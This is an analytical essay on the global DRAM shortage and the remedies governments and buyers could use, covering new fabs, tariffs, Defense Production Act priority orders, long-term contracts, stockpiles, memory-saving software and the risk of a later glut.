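US allies and partners make nearly all the DRAM that Americans use. *Semiconductor Imports and U.S. National Security* (2025), a submission by the think tank CNAS to the Section 232 investigation, points out that imports can strengthen security by giving defence companies chips at competitive prices. Replacing imports with more expensive domestic chips would leave less money for other military needs.

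History mostly supports this view. In 1987 the feared foreign supplier was Japan, a close ally. Two years later the Japanese politician Shintaro Ishihara suggested that Japan could shift the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States. Japan never did this, and the United States kept its lead in military electronics for decades while Asian companies made most of the world's DRAM.

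Good relations with South Korea and Taiwan make an embargo unlikely, but friendly governments cannot prevent every stoppage. A war would interrupt supply just when the American armed forces needed more of it. Fighting in Korea would threaten most of the world's DRAM production and probably involve the roughly 28,500 American troops stationed there. American buyers would need stocks or another source of supply if fabs in South Korea or Taiwan had to stop.

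## What governments and buyers can do

Few of the remedies under discussion would relieve the DRAM shortage before 2028. Several would help with other risks, such as a war in Asia or a government's control over supply, and others would only move chips from one buyer to another.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Time before it helps | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fabs | Scarcity, and disruption if they are in new places | Three years or more | Producers and taxpayers |
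| Tariffs on memory | Disruption and leverage, if they move production | Three years or more, though prices rise at once | Mostly buyers in the country that imposes them |
| Priority orders | Scarcity, for chosen users only | Weeks | Customers whose orders slip |
| Long-term agreements | Scarcity, for those who sign | From the first delivery | The signatory if prices fall, and other buyers until then |
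| Stockpiles | Disruption and leverage | Once full | The owner, and other buyers while it fills |
| Using less memory | Scarcity | Months | Operators, in engineering work |

### New fabs

A new fab adds wafers, which makes it the most direct answer to scarcity and also one of the slowest. Dan Kim of the research firm TechInsights told a seminar at South Korea's parliament in September that expanding a fab takes three years or more, according to 박 (2026), in *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다*. These are the main DRAM projects:

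| Company | Site | First output | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | Boise, Idaho, first fab | Mid-2027 | Part of a federal award of up to $6.2 billion, plus a tax credit |
| Micron | Boise, Idaho, second fab | End of 2028 | As above |
| Micron | Clay, New York | 2029 | As above, plus up to $5.5 billion from New York State |
| Micron | Hiroshima, Japan | About 2028 | Up to ¥500 billion from Japan |
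| Samsung | Pyeongtaek, South Korea, fifth fab | 2028 | Korean tax credit |
| SK hynix | Yongin, South Korea, first fab | 2027 | Korean tax credit |
| Samsung and SK hynix | South-western Korea, four fabs | Probably the 2030s | Power, water and other infrastructure |
| CXMT | Shanghai | Reportedly 2027 | State funds own shares in the company |

Micron expects the first wafers from Idaho in mid-2027, as 鲍 reports, but volume will be small at first because a wafer takes months to process, early yields are low, and customers have to test the chips before they buy many. Micron poured the first concrete for its New York fab in July 2026, almost four years after announcing it (박, 2026, *4년 기다린 마이크론 뉴욕 메가팹…2029년부터 D램 생산*).

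Companies can add DRAM capacity faster by taking over an existing plant than by building a new one. CSIS mentions partnerships with chipmakers whose plants could switch to memory. Micron has done something similar in Taiwan, where it agreed in January 2026 to buy a PSMC fab for $1.8 billion and expected significant DRAM output from the second half of 2027. However, this adds to the production that a blockade of Taiwan would stop.

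The American tax credit could be worth far more than the direct award. In 2025, Congress raised it from 25% to 35% of qualifying investment for projects that start construction by the end of 2026. Micron plans to invest more than $250 billion in the United States through 2035, according to DIGITIMES's *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout* (2026). If $100 billion of that qualified, the credit would be $35 billion, more than five times the award.

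With a gross margin of 87%, Micron would probably expand without this money. But the subsidy can change where it builds, so taxpayers should judge it as insurance against disruption in Asia. That insurance would be real but partial. Washington and Micron intend the United States to make 10% of the world's DRAM by 2035, which would be two-thirds of Taiwan's present share. If the United States uses a quarter of the world's DRAM, that output would cover only 40% of its needs.

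The subsidy for SK hynix's Indiana plant, more than $450 million according to CSIS, provides less protection because the plant will package HBM using DRAM dies that still come from Korea.

The Korean plan is much larger. Samsung and SK hynix intend to spend 800 trillion won, or about $600 billion, on the four south-western fabs, and the government wants to prepare the industrial site within five years. The fabs would be well over 200 km from the North Korean border and away from the existing cluster. A local power failure or an artillery attack would therefore stop less of the country's output, though a full-scale war could still stop all of it.

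### Tariffs

A tariff on memory would raise prices immediately, while any new fabs it encouraged would take years to arrive. The United States has so far only threatened one. The duty it announced in January 2026, after President Trump found that chip imports threatened national security, did not include DRAM chips.

That 25% duty is very narrow and has little effect on the memory market. Perkins Coie's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232* explains that it applies to processors, and products containing them, within two small ranges of computing performance and memory bandwidth. One range covers bandwidths of 4,500 to 5,000 GB per second, which includes NVIDIA's H200 at 4,800. Imports are exempt if they are for American data centres that need over 100 megawatts of new power, or for repairs, research, start-ups, consumer electronics, industrial uses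 or the public sector. The duty's main use seems to be collecting the government's 25% fee on H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China.

Two days after the proclamation, at the ceremony for Micron's New York site, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened to go much further, saying memory makers "can pay a 100% tariff, or they can build in America" (PC Gamer, *Spraying kerosene over the DRAM inferno*, 2026). In July he called on Samsung to expand memory production in the United States (Farooqui, *US government wants Samsung to make more memory chips in the country*, 2026). Samsung's Texas fabs make processors, and converting them to DRAM would require different tools.

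Suppose Washington imposed the 100% tariff while every fab was full. If American buyers use a quarter of the world's DRAM, and all buyers cut their purchases by 0.3% for each 1% rise in price, the price excluding the tariff would fall by about 15%. American buyers would then pay about 70% more and get 15% less DRAM, which would go to buyers elsewhere. Producers would bear part of the tariff by receiving a lower price. If American buyers used half of the world's DRAM, the price they pay would rise by only about 44%, because producers would have fewer customers elsewhere.

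The tariff would also not apply to much of the memory it targets. Kim expects American demand to account for 97% of HBM in 2026, but most HBM goes first to Taiwan, where TSMC packages it with processors. To reach that HBM, the tariff would have to cover finished accelerators and servers, which would raise the cost of the data centres that the government wants companies to build.

Threatening chip tariffs may achieve more than imposing them. According to Perkins Coie, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan have reached framework agreements with Washington that could reduce their exposure to the tariffs in return for investment in the United States. But a DRAM fab that a company agreed to build today would produce little before 2030.

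Existing tariffs also raise the cost of building fabs. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The self-defeating trade policy affecting memory chips* that duties on steel, aluminium and copper work against the government's aim of making more chips at home. The frame of Micron's Idaho fab contains about 70,000 tons of steel. Since April, the duties have applied to the full value of covered metal goods instead of only their metal content, although a 15% cap applies to some industrial and electrical equipment until the end of 2027.

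The duties do raise the cost of building a fab, but steel is a small part of that cost. If fabricated steel costs $4,000 a ton, the frame costs $280 million, and a 50% increase would add $140 million. That is less than 1% of the $15–20 billion that CSIS gives for a memory fab. Copper and cooling equipment would add more, but the Competitive Enterprise Institute gives no total and does not show that the duties have delayed a fab. At current profits, a producer would probably not postpone a fab over a cost increase of a few percent.

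### Priority orders

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US government put its own needs, and those of programmes it approves, ahead of other customers' needs. An authorised buyer issues a "rated" order, which must carry a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a certification statement. The two levels are DX and DO, and DX orders take precedence. The supplier has 10 working days to accept or reject a DX order and 15 for a DO order, according to BIS's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024). A supplier that accepts then passes the rating on to its own American suppliers for the parts it needs.

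Suppose Micron's Virginia plant can ship 1,000 chips in June and has promised all of them to a carmaker. If a missile contractor then places a rated order for 100 of the same chips, Micron has to ship those first. The order doesn't increase the plant's output, so the carmaker gets only 900 on time. A rated order takes precedence even over unrated orders that the supplier accepted earlier, under the Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026). The Defense Production Act protects Micron if the carmaker sues over the delay.

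The Act's greatest weakness for memory is that it has no force abroad. It binds every company located in the United States, including foreign-owned ones, but BIS states that even an American company's foreign subsidiary may decline a rated order. Most of Micron's DRAM comes from Taiwan, so the Act does not cover it. The government could place rated orders with American distributors and server makers that hold imported modules, but that would give it access only to their stock, not to a fab in Korea.

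There is no public record of a president invoking the Defense Production Act (DPA) specifically to obtain memory. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists recent uses for pandemic supplies, munitions, clean energy, minerals and natural gas, but none for memory chips. But rated orders have almost certainly covered some memory, because the Pentagon places roughly 300,000 of them a year and the ratings pass down to component makers.

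The law's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so the government could also approve priority for a telephone network or hospital system. The president can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian buyers. DRAM is plainly scarce, but the last condition is harder to meet because defence needs only small quantities.

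Congress may narrow these powers. A bill described by the Congressional Research Service would limit priority orders to declared emergencies and natural disasters. It would also extend the Defense Production Act, most of which was due to expire on 30 September 2026, for five years. President Trump turned to the Act again in October to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026). He could not use it to cap memory prices, because Congress let the Act's price-control powers expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes.

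Export licences are another way to favour American customers. Exporters of accelerators to China must already certify that their sales will not delay American orders. In the House Select Committee on China's *Letter to the Department of Commerce on DRAM Shortages and Export Licensing* (2026), John Moolenaar warned that a shortage of HBM could undermine this promise. His concern is reasonable, because NVIDIA could deliver every American order on schedule and still use HBM for China that would otherwise have gone into additional accelerators for American buyers. For example, two H200s carry about as much HBM as one Rubin GPU.

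### The industry's case against intervention

SEMI's *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), a 1 July letter from the trade association to four cabinet secretaries, argues that the market is already responding. SEMI projects that memory makers' bit output will grow 19% a year and expects spending on DRAM equipment to rise 29% to $37 billion in 2026. Producers are also using long-term agreements and reserving supply for critical sectors. SEMI warns that interfering with prices or capacity decisions could end up "prolonging the demand downturn", by which it presumably means the shortage, since the rest of the letter describes a surge in demand.

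SEMI does ask Washington to extend the tax credit beyond 2026, widen it to cover suppliers and chip design, and ease environmental permits. These measures would benefit SEMI's members, which include the companies that build and equip fabs. SEMI also suggests tax credits for people who buy electronics. While fabs are full, such credits would help buyers bid against one another for the same chips, and much of the money would go to memory producers.

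One of SEMI's smaller and better ideas is for the Food and Drug Administration to speed up approval of medical devices redesigned for newer types of memory. This would cost little and let device makers stop relying on types that producers are abandoning, though it would not increase the supply of DRAM.

The best historical test of SEMI's warning is the US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement of September 1986. American producers had accused Japanese companies of selling DRAM below cost. Under the agreement, the Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company, based on its production costs plus a profit. Japan also agreed to monitor prices in other countries so that buyers could not buy cheap chips there. In early 1987 Japan's trade ministry pressed producers to cut output. The US government considered this insufficient and put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods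 that April, including some computers and televisions.

Demand for computers then recovered, and by 1988 DRAM was short. Spot prices for common chips at least doubled, and Apple raised the prices of its computers. The agreement contributed to the shortage, because price floors and production cuts had left the industry less prepared for the recovery. Producers were also switching to one-megabit chips, and yields on these were still low. American computer makers paid for a policy meant to help American chipmakers, most of which had already stopped making DRAM. Much of the gain went to Japanese producers and to Samsung, which was free to sell at the higher prices and expand.

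The 1986 episode supports SEMI's warning about interference with prices and output. It is weaker evidence against the measures buyers want in 2026, because the 1986 agreement was meant to raise prices and American chipmakers had asked for it. Shortages can also happen without government intervention. Producers cut output on their own in 2022 and 2023, and a shortage followed within about two years. In both cases the harm began with output cuts during a slump, which suggests that governments worried about shortages should watch the memory market most closely when prices are low.

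### What buyers can do by contract

Buyers can influence who gets memory chips first, even when no law sets priorities. According to AEI's *Financial markets are sounding the alarm on memory chips*, large technology companies pay a premium for multiyear contracts, which leaves fewer chips for consumer devices and cars.

Smaller buyers might obtain similar terms by ordering together. A million 64 GB modules cost about $1 billion at the average price of the third quarter of 2026, close to the $1.2 billion average commitment behind Micron's agreements. A purchasing group for hospitals or universities could offer a producer an order of that size over several years, though few of its members could do so alone. The members would have to accept the same risk of overpaying that a cloud company accepts.

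The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Action Needed to Avoid Memory Loss* warns that the shortage is already affecting federal contractors. From December 2027, the ban on Chinese memory in federal purchases will leave those contractors competing for chips from fewer suppliers. Federal agencies therefore have a reason to start testing a second supplier's modules before then, which takes engineering time but only a few sample chips.

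### Stockpiles

A stockpile can cover a sudden loss of supply, but not a lasting shortage. Its value depends on who may use it. At $1.90 per gigabit, a 64 GB module costs $973, so $1 billion buys about a million. That is only about 11 hours of world DRAM production, but it is enough for 62,500 servers with 1 TB each. Those modules would cover many repairs if the government reserved them for hospitals, telephone networks and military systems. A stock covering four weeks of all American demand would cost nearly $15 billion if the country uses a quarter of the world's DRAM.

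Filling a government reserve of memory modules during a shortage would raise prices for other buyers. The purchase equals about 0.5% of a quarter's world output. If buyers respond to price as weakly as before, prices would have to rise about 1.7% for others to cut their purchases by that much. On quarterly sales of $192.6 billion, that increase would come to over $3 billion. Contracts with price caps would shield some buyers, but the total cost to the rest could still exceed what the government paid for the modules. Spreading the purchase over two years would make each quarter's price increase smaller without reducing the total cost much.

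A year earlier, when DRAM averaged about $0.50 per gigabit, the same modules would have cost $256 million. In a glut, producers also have spare output, so the purchase would barely affect other buyers. Buying in 2026 is therefore justified only for small stocks for users who could not safely wait.

Buyers who stock up during a shortage risk overpaying. During the 1988 shortage, Apple bought large quantities of DRAM near the peak in prices. Prices then fell, and Apple's profits suffered in early 1989 as it used up the expensive chips.

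The modules also become outdated. DDR5 does not fit a socket made for DDR4, and the servers that a stockpile is meant to repair will eventually retire. The solution is rotation, in which users take the oldest modules and the manager replaces them with new ones:

age of the oldest module in years = modules in stock ÷ modules used per year

If hospitals and telephone companies drew 500,000 modules a year from a regularly refilled stock of one million, no module would have to be stored for more than two years. A government could pay distributors to manage the stock, since they already handle such orders. Stocks for weapons work differently, because the equipment may need the same model of chip for decades.

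HBM is harder to stockpile because each generation suits only certain accelerators and installing a stack requires a packaging plant. Even so, the most successful memory stockpile so far is the 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese companies bought before the American controls took effect. These stacks have supported Huawei's accelerators for about two years. The companies had a clear warning, bought before the 2025 price surge and knew which chips would use the stacks.

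### Using less memory

Software can relieve a memory shortage faster than building a fab can. TurboQuant, a method Google researchers published in 2025, compresses a language model's key-value cache without retraining the model. It applies a random rotation to each list of numbers in the cache, which spreads the information evenly across the list. It can then round every number to one of a few preset values with little error. A one-bit correction reduces bias when the model compares the compressed numbers.

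In tests on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, TurboQuant at 3.5 bits per number matched the average score of the usual 16 bits on long-document tasks, and at 2.5 bits it scored slightly lower. The model also found a sentence hidden in a document of about 100,000 tokens as reliably with the cache compressed to a quarter of its size as with the full cache. Google later advertised calculations up to eight times as fast, but the comparison was with 32-bit numbers, which few operators use for this purpose. The accuracy results come from a small model and may not hold for the largest ones.

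Storing the cache at 3.5 bits would shrink it from 42.9 GB to 9.4 GB for a 128,000-token conversation with the earlier 70-billion-weight model. A B300 accelerator could then hold 21 such conversations instead of four and produce up to about 630 tokens a second instead of 132, if decompression took no time. The saving is much smaller for short conversations, because the model's weights still need 70 GB. An operator that already stores its cache at 8 or 4 bits would also gain less.

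Buyers can also use less conventional DRAM. Meta reported in 2022 that moving rarely used data to compressed memory or flash had saved 20–32% of the memory across millions of its servers. Microsoft researchers found that up to a quarter of the DRAM in its cloud servers could sit unused because all the processors in the same server were busy. Their system, Pond, lets several servers share a pool of memory, which they estimated would cut DRAM costs by 7% with little loss of speed. Pooling needs new hardware, so it would take longer than a software change.

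Whether such savings reduce the demand for memory depends on how much more people use AI when it becomes cheaper:

new memory use ÷ old memory use = (1 − s) × (1 − m × s)^(−e)

Here s is the share of memory saved per task, m is memory's share of the task's cost, and e measures how strongly use responds to price. If a method halves the memory per task and memory is half of the cost, the task becomes 25% cheaper. Total memory use then falls unless e is above 2.4. If memory is 68% of the cost, the threshold drops to about 1.7. Nobody has a reliable figure for e in AI services, but the calculation shows that growing use does not automatically cancel a saving.

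Past memory savings have often gone into more capable models. Llama 3 8B uses a quarter as much cache per token as Llama 2 7B, but Meta then extended the maximum conversation length from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000, so the cache for a full-length conversation grew from about 2 GB to 17 GB. Few conversations reach that limit, and users get something valuable for the extra memory. Still, while customers are waiting for accelerators, operators will probably use any memory they save to serve more customers. AI companies would then get more work from each chip, but a hospital waiting for server memory modules would see little relief.

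### If the shortage turns into a glut

The fabs now under construction could open just as AI companies cut their spending. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that in July investors were already weighing a return to oversupply. *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks* (Castellano, 2026) suggests that the main danger may come only when the new plants start up. Kim disagrees, arguing that AI has changed the old cycle of shortage and glut because AI companies are beginning to earn profits, which should keep demand for memory from falling.

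The weak response of buyers to price, which made prices rise so far, could also make them fall a long way. Suppose output grows 19% a year for two years, as SEMI projects, for a total of 42%. If buyers' response to price stays as weak as in the earlier examples, the average price would end up as follows:

| Change in demand over two years, at an unchanged price | Average price per gigabit |
|---|---|
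| +42% | $1.90 |
| +10% | $0.82 |
| −20% | $0.28 |

Prices could fall by more than half even if demand did not shrink. At $0.82, most producers would still do well, since the price was about $0.50 in autumn 2025. At $0.28, some would probably lose money. The table overstates the fall if cheap DRAM leads phone and PC makers to put much more of it in each device. If demand responded to price as strongly as older research found, the price in the last row would be about $1.40.

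Long-term agreements would shift some of the loss from producers to cloud companies, which would have to pay the agreed minimum or take chips they did not need. But some buyers might not honor these agreements. Solar panel makers signed similar contracts for polysilicon, their main raw material, during the shortage of 2006 to 2008. Its price then fell from over $400 a kilogram to around $20 by the end of 2012, and many buyers renegotiated or went bankrupt. Micron has reduced this risk by collecting large cash deposits. A cloud company with other profitable businesses is also more likely to pay than a young AI company that relies on borrowed money.

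Producers' shareholders would bear much of the rest, along with workers whose bonuses depend on profits. Taxpayers would also bear some of the loss. Hefei and other Chinese public investors own shares in CXMT, South Korea would have built power and water systems for fabs that might stand half empty, and the United States would have paid for part of Micron's fabs without owning their output. Governments might then face demands for rescues like those of Hynix and Elpida.

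A slump would at first help buyers of phones, PCs and hospital servers. It could hurt them later if producers cut investment again, or if a weak producer failed and left fewer suppliers for the next boom. A slump would also be the cheapest time to build a reserve. At $0.28 per gigabit, $1 billion would buy about seven million modules, and the orders would give fabs some business while demand was weak.
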